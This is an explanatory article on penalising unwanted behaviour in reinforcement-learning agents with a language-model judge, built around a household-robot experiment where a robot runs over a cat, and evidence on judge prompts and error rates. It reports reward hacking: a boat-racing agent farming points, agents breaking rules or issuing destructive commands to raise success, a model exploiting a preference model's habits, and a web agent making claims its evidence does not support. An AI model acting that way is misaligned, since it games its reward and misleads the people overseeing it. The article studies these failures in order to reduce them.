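# Using a language model's feedback to penalise unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

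## How rewards train an agent, and where a language model comes in

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated house or a conversation. Its designers assign a number, called the reward, to what happens there, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in later attempts. Developers use this method to train programs that play games or control robots, and as one stage in training leading language models.

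The agent learns to do whatever increases its reward. If a cleaning robot earns points for speed and loses none for broken crockery, training will favour breaking crockery whenever that saves time. One remedy is to have a large language model evaluate what the agent did, and to lower the reward when the evaluation is bad. The language model in this role is called the judge. The target behaviour is what the designers want to remove, and the penalty is the amount subtracted from the reward.

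### One agent, step by step

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The situation (textbooks call it the state) is the current temperature. The thermostat has two actions, turning the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At first the policy chooses almost at random, and the temperature swings about. After many episodes, which are complete attempts from start to end, the thermostat has learned to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

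For example, suppose the room starts at 65°F, warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off, and an episode lasts five steps. A thermostat that keeps the heater on takes the room through 66, 67, 68, 69 and 70 degrees and earns rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode, so the return from the first step is 3. Most algorithms discount later rewards. With a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay, the return is about 2.2. The first "on" action earns no immediate reward, so all its credit comes from later rewards.

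The algorithm then subtracts the return it expected from this return, and the difference is called the advantage. A coin-tossing thermostat that starts at 65°F collects about 0.27 on average, so 2.2 is much better than expected, and the algorithm makes "on at 65°F" more likely. Actions become more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. A penalty works only by lowering the return, which lowers the probability of the actions that came before it, whether or not they had anything to do with the offence.

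Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected return. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a separate network, the critic, to predict the return from the current situation. It also limits how much one update can change the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the agent make several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's return with the group's average, so it doesn't need a critic.

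These ideas also apply when the agent is itself a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), treats the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or part of a word), the policy as the language model, and an episode as one full response. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the response, without discounting.

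### What a task reward leaves out

The task reward is the reward for doing the task, before anyone adds a judge's opinion to it. The thermostat's task reward depends only on temperature. A policy that switches the boiler on and off every ten seconds, and wears it out within a year, earns as much as one that switches it less often and keeps the room equally warm. If the rapid switching keeps the room in the right band slightly more often, it earns more, and training will push the agent towards it.

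In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, Whittingham deliberately built a case of this kind. A simulated household robot was rewarded for reaching a piece of fruit quickly, and the reward did not depend on what happened to a cat in its way.

In more practical settings, an agent can often earn more reward by breaking the rules that its reward omits. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that make phone calls and settle support tickets for people. Such an agent should not ring outside business hours or skip a bank's authentication steps, but breaking these rules often raises its apparent success rate, so a reward for success alone can't teach them. Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. A small language model trained on task success alone committed 3.71 violations per episode,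 such as destructive commands. When training also penalised each harmful action, the model committed 0.66. Task success was about the same, at 12% without the penalty and 10% with it. Both rates are too low to show much about how the penalty would affect a competent agent's success, but the fall in violations is large compared with the variation between the five runs in each condition.

A reward can also directly encourage unwanted behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for collecting items and winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

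The penalty in Li and Shi's experiment came from fixed rules, not a language model. Rules suit an offence like deleting a database, which a program can recognise from the command. They are much less useful for detecting that an agent was dismissive to a distressed customer, which a language model might be able to do.

### Three uses of a language model in a reward

A language model can turn an engineer's description of a goal into a short program that computes the reward. For the thermostat, the program might subtract a little each time the heater switches. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such systems, including Text2Reward, which turns a goal in plain language into a Python function with a person in the loop, and Eureka, which adds an evolutionary search over candidate functions. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026),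 the model writes sets of reward functions and refines them using people's feedback on videos. Engineers can read and debug this code, and training needs no further calls to the language model, as *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) points out. The same tutorial lists among the drawbacks that evolutionary search needs a very large amount of computation. A more basic limit for removing unwanted behaviour is that code can only count what some variable records.

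The language model can instead supply the whole reward. It reads a record of the thermostat's night and says whether the thermostat did well, and its answer is converted into a number that serves as the reward. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared language models that choose actions with language models that provide the reward for training another agent. They concluded that the models are very good at providing rewards, even without fine-tuning for the task.

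The remaining option is to add a term to a reward that already exists. The thermostat still earns its 1 for every step in the right band, but it loses some reward if the judge finds that it abused the boiler. The added term can be a bonus, but against unwanted conduct it is mainly a penalty. Keeping the task reward matters a good deal. When Li and Shi trained agents on a penalty with no reward for success, task success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid breaking a rule is to do nothing.

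### From human judges to language models

The first judges whose opinions were used to reward agents were people. In TAMER, which Lambert counts among the first systems to resemble the modern method, people scored an agent's actions. Those scores trained a reward model, a network that predicts the judge's verdict so that the judge doesn't have to review everything the agent does. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of agents playing Atari games, trained a network to predict those choices, and used its predictions to train the agents. InstructGPT used this approach to train a language model to follow instructions. ChatGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight changes in data collection, made the approach famous.

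In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judge with GPT-3 and used its answer as the whole reward. Their prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective (as examples or as a description), a text version of what happened in the episode, and a question asking whether the agent's behaviour met the objective. A small program turned the reply into 0 or 1.

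One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. The agent played the second player on behalf of users with different preferences, such as one who rejects any offer below 30% of the total. GPT-3 could label the agent's decisions accurately from a single example if the example came with a short explanation. Without the explanation, labelling accuracy fell by 32% on average and the accuracy of the trained agents by 29%. Across their experiments, the trained agents were about as accurate as the labels. The tasks were small, and for the Ultimatum Game the researchers collected GPT-3's answers to 50 proposals in advance instead of querying it during training. Still, the experiment showed that a general-purpose language model could replace the usual reward function.

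Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, added a language model's scores to the task reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, the agent had to pick up a key and reach a door. It received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a small penalty for each step. For every other item on the grid, GPT-3.5, in the role of a "socially and morally aware person", scored the consequence of touching it from −10 to 10. Breaking a vase scored −3. When a vase was on the shortest path, an agent trained without the language model hit the vase in 215 of 300 evaluation episodes, while the agent trained with the language model never hit it.

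That result is harder to interpret because Wang's agent also followed a precaution rule. Before moving, it asked GPT-3.5 about items in the neighbouring cells, and the worse a bad item's score, the more likely the agent was to avoid it. The vases may have survived because of the added reward, the precaution, or both. GPT-3.5 also never had to work out what the agent had done, since the program gave it a phrase such as "breaking a vase".

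In another of Wang's grids, one route to the door led through ten vases and the other through a person, whom the agent would kill. GPT-3.5 gave killing the person the lowest score available, −10, and breaking a vase −3. Each score was defensible, but the ten vases added up to −30, so the total reward wrongly favoured killing the person. To fix this, Wang had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of whole episodes and raised the value of the actions in the one it picked. Near the end of training, the agent went ten evaluation episodes in a row without touching the person.

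### Added terms in current training

Reward shaping means adding a term to the task reward to guide learning, and it is much older than language models. Yang and colleagues find that language model developers use it to control the length, format, style, grammar and readability of responses, and to give credit for progress at intermediate steps. Many of these terms need no judge, since a program can count tokens or check a format. The survey describes shaping as a way to speed up learning or steer behaviour without much changing which policy is best, and one strict form, potential-based shaping, leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was. However, a penalty against a target behaviour that earns task reward must change which policy is best, because the best policy under the task reward alone includes that behaviour.

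The survey also warns that every added term gives the agent something new to exploit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) address this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* by adding penalties as training proceeds. They trained a language model as a clinical counsellor, and its original reward was the score of a preference model, a network fitted to psychologists' choices between replies. Every five training steps, a large language model searched recent replies for habits that the preference model seemed to favour, and it could add one penalty to a list. A smaller language model then checked every reply against the list, and the reward fell by 0.5 for each habit it found. Over the last 50 of 200 steps, this agent averaged 3.84 on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, against 3.39 for an agent trained on the preference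 score alone. Its preference score was lower, at 0.92 against 1.00.

Some systems combine these uses. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that search for information over many steps. A language model supplies the main reward by grading the final answer from 0 to 1, and the training then subtracts penalties for behaviour such as giving up after very few tool calls. The total can't fall below zero, so penalties have no effect on an attempt whose answer scored 0.

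### What an experiment has to establish

Anyone who trains an agent with a judge's penalty, and then reports that the target behaviour has declined, has three questions to answer.

Kwon and colleagues could check GPT-3's labels against known rules, which mattered because wrong labels would have trained the agents wrongly. Most uses of a language model as a judge have no such rule to check against, because a rule would make the judge unnecessary. If the judge fails to flag the target behaviour (a miss), the agent continues to be rewarded for it. If the judge flags something harmless (a false alarm), the agent learns to avoid that instead. Yang and colleagues list known weaknesses of language models in this role, including a bias towards longer answers and sensitivity to the order of answers.

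A verdict often covers a whole episode, but the learning algorithm changes the probability of single actions, so a penalty can fall on the wrong ones. As Lambert explains, GRPO in its usual form gives every token of a response the same advantage. If a response is penalised for a false claim at the end, its helpful opening paragraph also becomes less likely. Li and Shi could put each penalty on the tokens of the offending action because their rules identified that action. A judge that returns only "acceptable" or "not acceptable" for the whole episode does not identify which action to penalise.

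Adding a penalty to an existing agent means training it further, and further training alone can change how an agent behaves, so the penalty may not be the cause of a change. Baldo and colleagues had a second run for comparison, on the same task and for the same number of steps but without penalties. In that run, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. It rose in the same way in the penalised run until a penalty that explicitly covered the habit took effect.

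## A complete small example: a household robot, a fruit and a cat

Whittingham's household robot is a good first example because one person completed the whole procedure in four working weeks, on a budget of about $100. The unwanted behaviour is also easy to count. The cat is either alive or dead at the end of an episode, so both the judge's verdicts and the retrained robot could be checked against the actual outcome.

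### The game and the first policy

The robot moves around Homegrid, a cartoon home on a grid of 14 by 12 tiles. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced Homegrid to test whether agents can use plain-language remarks, such as hints about where an object is. The original version has 38 tasks involving household objects and bins. Whittingham removed the extra objects and added the cat. If the robot moves onto the cat, the cat dies and leaves a blood stain.

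At the start of each episode, the program puts the robot and the fruit in random positions at least three tiles apart. It then picks a random point on the straight line between them and puts the cat on the nearest tile that the robot can enter. The robot moves north, south, east or west. The episode ends when the robot is facing the fruit, or after 100 steps. Running over the cat kills it but doesn't end the episode, so the robot can still collect its reward.

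That reward arrives only when the robot reaches the fruit:

reward = 1 − c × (t / 100)

Here t is the step number, and c is the largest deduction for slowness, which Whittingham set at 0.9. A robot that arrives at step 10 earns 0.91, and one that arrives on the last step earns 0.1. A robot that runs out of time earns nothing.

Suppose the robot, the cat and the fruit are in one row, and driving straight ahead takes 10 steps. Going round the cat takes 12 steps and earns 0.892, which is 0.018 less than driving straight. The learning algorithm was PPO with the default settings of a standard software library. Those settings include a discount of 0.99 per step (Stable-Baselines3, *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*), which widens the gap to about 0.03. The advantage of killing the cat is small, but the reward includes no penalty for killing it. If the fruit is diagonally across the room,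 there is often an equally short path that misses the cat, but both paths earn the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer either one.

The robot had the information it needed to avoid the cat. Its input was a simplified map with four layers, which marked the robot, the tiles it could enter, the fruit and the cat.

Training took ten hours on a laptop and covered 13 million steps, or about a million episodes. Whittingham then ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes. The robot found the fruit in 99.0% of them, and the cat survived in 37.6%. The average episode lasted 11.5 steps.

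### Ten thousand verdicts for $20

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images as well as text. It cost 15 cents per million input tokens, according to OpenAI's July release announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). Whittingham sent it one picture for each step of all 10,000 episodes and paid $20 in total, or a fifth of a cent per episode.

The prompt described the pictures as showing a domestic helper robot acting in a home, and gave the model the role of a supervisor who provides feedback. It then listed three questions: what happens over the course of the images, whether the robot's actions align with human values and why, and the human values question again, to be answered only with true or false. Training used only this last answer. The first two questions were included so that the model would analyse what had happened before giving a verdict.

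The prompt doesn't mention the cat, or animals, or any particular value. Unlike GPT-3.5 in Wang's grid world, GPT-4o-mini had to work out for itself, from a series of small cartoon pictures, that a cat had died, and then object to it without being asked about cats. It usually did:

| | Cat survived | Cat died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge approved | 3,748 | 188 |
| Judge condemned | 12 | 6,052 |
| Total | 3,760 | 6,240 |

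The judge approved 188 of the 6,240 episodes in which the cat died, a miss rate of 3.0%. It rejected 12 of the 3,760 harmless episodes, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

GPT-4o-mini's written answers show that it mistook the blood for a spill in many of the misses. In one, it described the robot moving towards a red stain, possibly to clean it up, and praised its "proactive approach to cleanliness". The robot had moved towards a cat, and the stain appeared only afterwards, so the model had also confused the order of the pictures. Whittingham thinks more realistic drawings might have helped, but doubts that a human supervisor comparing the pictures from before and after the death would have made these mistakes.

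In one of the false alarms, the model described the robot picking something up from the floor and criticised it for not putting it away properly. No such object is obvious in the pictures. Some correct verdicts rested on equally unreliable descriptions. The model approved one harmless episode after describing the robot as perhaps preparing or serving food, although the robot could only move. The table counts that episode as a success. The model may not have interpreted the other 9,799 correctly judged episodes much more accurately, at least where the cat survived and approval was the easy answer.

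The miss rate was about ten times the false-alarm rate. *VLAW* (2026) describes a similar leniency in a newer and quite different judge, a Qwen3-VL model with four billion parameters that decides from 16 video frames whether a robot has succeeded at its task. When its plain yes-or-no answers were used, it judged too many failed attempts successful. *VLAW* therefore counts a success only when the model gives the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this substantially reduced the number of failures that the judge passed.

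### One changed phrase

The low error rates come from one particular wording of the prompt. In an earlier version, Whittingham used "violate human values" instead of "align with human values" to focus the judge on serious harm. GPT-4o-mini then gave negative feedback on almost every episode, which made the verdicts useless for training, since a robot can't learn from a verdict that is the same whatever it does.

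The direction of the change is odd. A robot can fail to express any human value without violating one, so asking about violations should, if anything, have produced fewer condemnations. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, but much newer models also have trouble with questions of this kind. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten frontier models, sometimes asking whether the model approved of a course of action and sometimes whether it opposed it. A model with a settled opinion should answer yes to one and no to the other. Huang tested the models in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning. In every one, some feature of the question's form, such as the word "yes" or the order of the options, measurably shifted the answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers changed even about a crushed cat, where one might expect them to be steadier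 than about a moral dilemma.

Whittingham noticed the problem because the bad prompt failed so completely. A wording that raised the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 5% would have been much harder to spot without a table like the one above.

### A network to stand in for the judge

Ideally, the next step would have been to call GPT-4o-mini after every training episode. Training the first policy had taken about a million episodes. Judging that many would cost about $2,000 at a fifth of a cent each. It would also take five to ten weeks if the requests ran one after another at three to six seconds each.

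Whittingham therefore trained a reward model to predict the verdicts. It was a small neural network that took the sequence of simplified maps from an episode, rather than the pictures, and produced a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the judge would approve. Anything above 0.5 counted as approval. The network matched the judge's verdict on 97.6% of 2,000 randomly chosen episodes kept out of its training.

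The 97.6% measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Those verdicts matched the cat's fate in 9,800 of the 10,000 episodes. A network that learned only to flag any episode in which the robot and the cat met on one tile would therefore agree with the judge about 98% of the time, which is very close to the actual score. Whittingham suspects that the network did find such a feature, and the maps have no layer for blood stains, so it could not have mistaken them for spills. The reward model may well have been more accurate than the judge whose verdicts it was trained on, but confirming this would require comparing the model's own verdicts with the cat's fate.

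All of the reward model's training episodes came from the first policy. As the robot's behaviour changed, the model had to score behaviour that was rare in those episodes, such as long periods of waiting. Whittingham does not describe a second round of judging to check these scores.

### Taking the reward away

Once the reward model was in place, it labelled each episode good or bad at the end. The robot received its usual reward for reaching the fruit if the label was good, and zero if it was bad.

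In the earlier example with everything in one row, the robot earned 0.91 for driving over the cat and 0.892 for going round it. Under the new rule, if the language model judges correctly, the robot still earns 0.892 for going round the cat but gets 0 for driving over it. The penalty therefore equals the reward the robot would otherwise have earned. It is largest when the robot drives over the cat and finishes quickly, and it can't push the reward below zero.

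This is a problem for a robot that hasn't yet learned a safe route, because it gets no reward for waiting until time runs out, just as it would get none for killing the cat. Whittingham therefore added a small reward for reaching step 100 without finding the fruit, provided that the verdict was good. With a larger reward, the robot might have given up on the fruit and waited for time to run out.

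Training continued from the first policy for another 13 million steps, with this extra reward set at 0.01. A second round of 13 million steps followed. Whittingham raised the reward for running out of time to 0.1, to make harmless behaviour more attractive, and reduced c to 0.8, so that even the slowest trip to the fruit would earn 0.2 and remain the better choice. Each of the three policies then had 10,000 evaluation episodes:

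| Policy | Largest deduction for slowness (c) | Reward for running out of time harmlessly | Episodes in which the cat survived | Episodes in which the robot reached the fruit | Average steps per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First policy | 0.9 | 0 | 37.6% | 99.0% | 11.5 |
| After round 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 93.6% | 89.9% | 20.7 |
| After round 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 17.2 |

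Cat deaths fell from 62.4% of episodes to 6.4% and then to 3.1%. The share of episodes in which the robot failed to reach the fruit rose from 1.0% to 5.9%.

Whittingham suggests that episodes became longer partly because the robot took longer routes around the cat, and also describes a "hesitation", in which the robot seems to avoid going near the cat at all. The failure rates show roughly how much each contributed. An episode in which the robot never reaches the fruit always lasts 100 steps, so the final policy's 5.9% of failures contributed 5.9 steps to its average of 17.2. The first policy's 1.0% of failures contributed 1.0 step. Failures therefore account for 4.9 of the 5.7 steps by which the average rose. The detours were short, as one would expect on a small grid. When the robot did reach the fruit, it took about 12.0 steps under the final policy, compared with 10.6 under the first.

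### What the author concedes

Whittingham acknowledges that a robot which still kills the cat in about 3% of episodes can't reasonably be considered safe, and that success in such a tiny world is weak evidence about physical robots or agents on the internet. The yes-or-no verdict was also a simplification that suited a cat that is either alive or dead, but most moral questions would need a judge that can express degrees.

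A more basic limitation is that the judge can only assess events it interprets correctly. GPT-4o-mini's mistake was failing to recognise that a cat had been killed, not approving of the killing, so better moral knowledge wouldn't have corrected it. As agents become more capable, their judges will have to follow more complicated events, including consequences that come much later.

Whittingham expects that a dog in the same home "might not fare so well", since the training only protected cats. The robot also could not detect the dog, because its map has a layer for the cat but none for any other animal. GPT-4o-mini might well flag the dog's death as unwanted, but it is used only during training. One proposal is to have a language model assess the predicted results of an action before the robot takes it, which would require a reliable model of the environment.

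### What else changed

Cat survival rose from 37.6% to 93.6% after 13 million steps of training with the judge's verdicts. Whittingham reports no run that continued from the first policy for the same number of steps without the verdicts. More training on the old reward probably would not have saved so many cats, since that reward was slightly higher for running them over whenever they blocked the shortest path. So the verdicts probably caused most of this first rise, but the improvement alone does not prove it. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) found that a constant signal did about as well as an image-based safety score in a driving task.

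The second round is much harder to interpret. Survival rose by another 3.3 percentage points, but the robot had also trained for twice as long with the verdicts, the deduction for slowness was smaller, and the reward for waiting was ten times as large. Any of these changes could have caused the rise. Suppose that the reward model missed 3% of killings, as the judge did, and that the robot hadn't found a way round the cat. In round 1, running the cat over and reaching the fruit in 10 steps was worth 0.027 on average (3% of 0.91), while waiting was worth 0.01. In round 2, the same killing was worth about 0.028 and waiting was worth 0.1. The better choice switched from killing to waiting, although the rule about bad verdicts hadn't changed.

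A higher reward for waiting can't be the whole explanation either, because it should have led to more waiting, and the robot ran out of time less often after round 2 than after round 1. Perhaps the extra training helped it find safe routes that it had missed before. Separating these effects would require a control run with the same starting policy and the same rewards for speed and for running out of time, but with every verdict counted as good. It would also require several runs of each kind, because 10,000 evaluation episodes measure one trained robot precisely but don't show how much another might differ.

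## Asking the language model for a judgement, and testing the judge first

A single phrase in Whittingham's prompt determined whether GPT-4o-mini gave useful verdicts or flagged almost every episode. Besides the wording, the designer chooses what record of the episode the judge reads, what form its answer takes, and whether each answer covers a whole episode or a single step. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from judges that decide whether an agent completed a task. Passing a failed attempt corresponds to missing unwanted behaviour, and rejecting a successful one corresponds to a false alarm.

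### What the judge reads

Screenshots keep everything that appeared on the screen, so nobody has to decide in advance what matters, but a long episode produces too many of them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts by agents operating Android phones, had people label each one as a success or a failure, and tested several judges against the labels. GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate when given 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, and 86.6% accurate when given 192 at a sixty-fourth, for about the same cost.

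Showing the judge only the final screen costs less but makes it less accurate. A judge that saw the last screenshot and a text listing of its contents was right in 76% to 84% of cases, depending on the language model. A simple judge that saw screenshots from the whole attempt was right in 85% to 91%. The gap could be larger for unwanted behaviour, because a support agent can insult a customer and still finish on a screen that shows a completed refund.

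A judge can work much better from well-chosen text than from images. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a judge to check whether each answer from a web-browsing agent was based on something that had appeared on the agent's screen. The judge first took notes on the relevant text and visual details in the screenshots, then made its decision from those notes. It agreed with human labels in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the attempt. When the same model judged the same attempts from images instead of notes, agreement was between 58% and 72%.

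Text that hasn't been selected for relevance is less helpful to a judge. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared screenshots with accessibility trees, a browser's text listings of everything on a page. Judges that read the listings recognised more of the successful attempts, while judges that saw screenshots were more often right when they declared a success. Judges given both did worse than judges given only screenshots, probably because most of a page listing is irrelevant to the question.

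Any description can omit details the judge needs. In one of Nam and colleagues' cases, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the extracted notes left out the visual details, so the judge could not confirm the answer. A program that turns game states into sentences can fail in the same way.

A raw action log avoids this interpretation. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had language models compare robots' behaviour directly from sequences of states and actions. Logs work well for offences that are visible in a command, but are much less useful for judging whether a movement looked threatening. They can also record changes that never appear on a screen. Wang and colleagues found seven attempts that GPT-5-mini misjudged under nearly every method because no screenshot showed the relevant change.

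A summary is the record that takes the least compute to judge, but the agent should not write it. In an example from Nam and colleagues, an agent reported that the health website WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. The page it had reached was a list of search results on subjects such as "Diabetes Burnout" and did not contain that statement. The strongest agent in their tests gave an answer that looked successful in 83.2% of tasks, but it had seen the required evidence and kept its claims within that evidence in only 48.6%. A judge that reads only the agent's closing message would pass most of the answers that looked successful but lacked this support.

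Long records also get cut off. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) instructs the judge to look for a truncation warning, assume nothing about the missing part, and fetch it if possible. If the judge can't fetch anything, the prompt should at least let it answer that it can't tell.

### What the judge is asked

Suppose the target behaviour is a support agent's habit of dismissing customers' problems. A yes-or-no prompt might read:

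> Here is the full log of a support conversation. Did the agent dismiss or belittle the customer's problem at any point? Quote the sentence that best supports "yes", or write NONE. Then answer YES, NO or CANNOT TELL.

A yes-or-no answer converts directly into a penalty, and a person can check the quotation. But the answer can't show degree, and the threshold between yes and no depends on the model. Asking for an explanation first doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. Klissarov and colleagues removed the step-by-step reasoning from their judge's prompts and found no statistically significant difference in the trained agents.

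A score can express degree, particularly if the prompt explains some of the numbers:

> Rate how dismissive the agent was from 0 to 10. 0 means it dealt with every concern the customer raised. 5 means it ignored one of them. 10 means it mocked the customer.

A comparison leaves out the scale:

> Conversations A and B are about the same fault. In which was the agent more dismissive? Answer A, B or SAME.

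In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested these formats on LunarLander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. Yu gave two Gemini models 2,046 text descriptions, each covering an episode from some moment to its end, drawn from five stages of an agent's training. The game's own reward determined the correct order of each pair. A tie counted as half right, so guessing would score 50%.

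| Judge | Scoring each description from 0 to 10 | Ranking a group of descriptions | Comparing two descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Scoring did worse than direct comparison largely because the models used so few of the available scores. Flash, the stronger model, gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of its pairs were tied. Among untied pairs, Flash-Lite's scores put about 63% in the right order, close to its 65% in direct comparisons, although the untied pairs were probably easier. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) similarly found that comparison had no advantage over scoring after the scores were recalibrated, so the models had ordered the papers about equally well under both methods. A designer who wants absolute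 verdicts can therefore still use scores, but should choose the cut-off from a hand-labelled sample.

The accuracies in the table are low partly because of the reference labels. When one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the judges' choices matched the game's reward in only 62% to 66% of pairs. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was standing motionless on both legs but didn't receive the landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The prompt didn't mention that rule, so it was reasonable to treat the two outcomes as equally good.

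Klissarov and colleagues also favour comparisons. Of the methods they tried, only comparison produced useful rewards in all four test domains, though direct scores did nearly as well on short web tasks. Comparison has a drawback for penalties that accuracy figures don't show, because it identifies the worse of two episodes even when neither is bad. If two conversations are both perfectly polite, one will still be judged worse unless the judge answers SAME.

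A checklist divides the question up:

> Answer YES or NO to each. 1. Did the agent respond to every concern the customer raised? 2. Did it tell the customer that the problem was minor? 3. Did it end the conversation while the customer was still asking for help?

Each answer on a checklist is easier to check than one overall verdict, but the list can miss forms of the behaviour that nobody thought of. Its quality also depends on who writes it. Wang and colleagues tested a judge that had a language model split each task into necessary sub-goals and then check them one at a time. It was less accurate than their simple judge with all five language models they tried, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. Nam and colleagues had people write the requirements. Two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, and their lists agreed on 48. This system had better results, but the two systems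 differ in too many other ways to credit the human-written lists. Still, it takes little work to test for this kind of agreement before using a list.

### An episode or a step

A judge that reads the whole episode has the context it needs to assess each action. For example, refusing a refund may be correct if the customer asked for one on somebody else's order, which the refusal alone doesn't show. Klissarov and colleagues found that in the dungeon game NetHack, a reward computed only from the current observation could make the agent perform very badly, because the reward didn't take earlier events into account.

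To find out which action was wrong as well, the designer can show the judge everything and ask about the parts:

> The agent's messages are numbered. List the number of every message that dismisses the customer's problem, or write NONE.

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) turned episodes into text, gave GPT-4 the text and the instruction, and asked which steps had helped to complete the task. When the instruction was to put a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge, taking the lettuce to the sink counted as helpful, but cooking it did not.

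Judging each step gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-step episodes will contain at least one false alarm.

### Judging what the judge could not do

Language models can judge behaviour well even when they are poor at choosing actions. When Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the actions itself, it performed poorly in three of their four domains. Agents trained on the judgements of Llama 3 and PaliGemma, which are less capable open models, did well in all four. Further tests suggested that language models choose actions poorly because they often can't tell which of two observations would follow an action, or which of two actions led to an observation. Choosing actions requires this knowledge, but judging an outcome that is already visible doesn't. Zhong and colleagues found that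 the advantage of judging was especially large in ScienceWorld, a text game with so many possible actions that picking the right one is much harder than recognising a useful one.

The advantage disappears when the judge can't recognise what happened. On sweep-into, a simulated robot-arm task, agents trained on PaliGemma's judgements succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma was also bad at predicting captions for images of the task. Training it on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o raised the agents' success rate considerably.

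Judging is also no easier than doing the task when checking an answer means solving the problem. If a user asks for the nearest car park, the judge has to work out which one is nearest. Wang and colleagues examined 78 attempts that Qwen2.5-VL-72B misjudged under at least four of five methods. In 27 of them, the model overlooked a condition such as "nearest".

### Routine checks

The basic check is to compare the judge's verdicts on a sample of episodes with labels from people who haven't seen those verdicts. People also disagree with each other. For example, Wang and colleagues' annotators gave the same label in 88.4% of paired judgements and had to discuss the rest. Comparing people's labels with each other will reveal an unclear definition of the target behaviour, which could otherwise be mistaken for a fault in the judge.

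If the behaviour is rare, a random sample will contain very few examples. It is better to sample separately from the attempts the judge accepted and those it rejected, as *CUA-Universe* (2026) does when testing agents that use desktop software. For each of 16 applications, three annotators labelled 30 accepted attempts and 30 rejected ones. Of the 480 accepted attempts, 475 were complete successes and five were partial ones. Of the 480 rejected attempts, 25 were complete successes. The researchers then weighted the results by how often the judge accepted and rejected attempts overall.

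That weighting can greatly change the estimated miss rate. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 10,000 episodes and passes the other 9,600, and people label 100 from each group. They find the target behaviour in 90 of the flagged episodes and 2 of the passed ones. The 100 passed episodes represent 9,600, so the estimate is 192 misses against 360 correct detections, a miss rate of 35%. Without the weighting, it would be 2 in 92, or about 2%. The false-alarm rate is about 0.4%. Because the miss rate estimate relies on only two cases in 100, its 95% interval would run from roughly 6% to 65%, so it's worth labelling more passed episodes than flagged ones.

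Misses and false alarms need separate figures because judges with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in the errors they make. On one set of phone tasks, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both 88.8% accurate. However, GPT-5.2's success verdicts were correct 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen's. As a judge of misconduct, Qwen would miss far more than GPT-5.2.

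A judge that compares two answers needs testing with them in both orders, because its verdict can depend on which comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the verdict failed to reverse when the answers were swapped 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Across the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), the average error after a swap was 31%, and the lowest was 24%. The direction of the bias can also vary for the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), its choice depended on the order in 329 comparisons, and it consistently chose the second answer in 273 of these. Designers therefore have to measure the bias with their own prompt and material.

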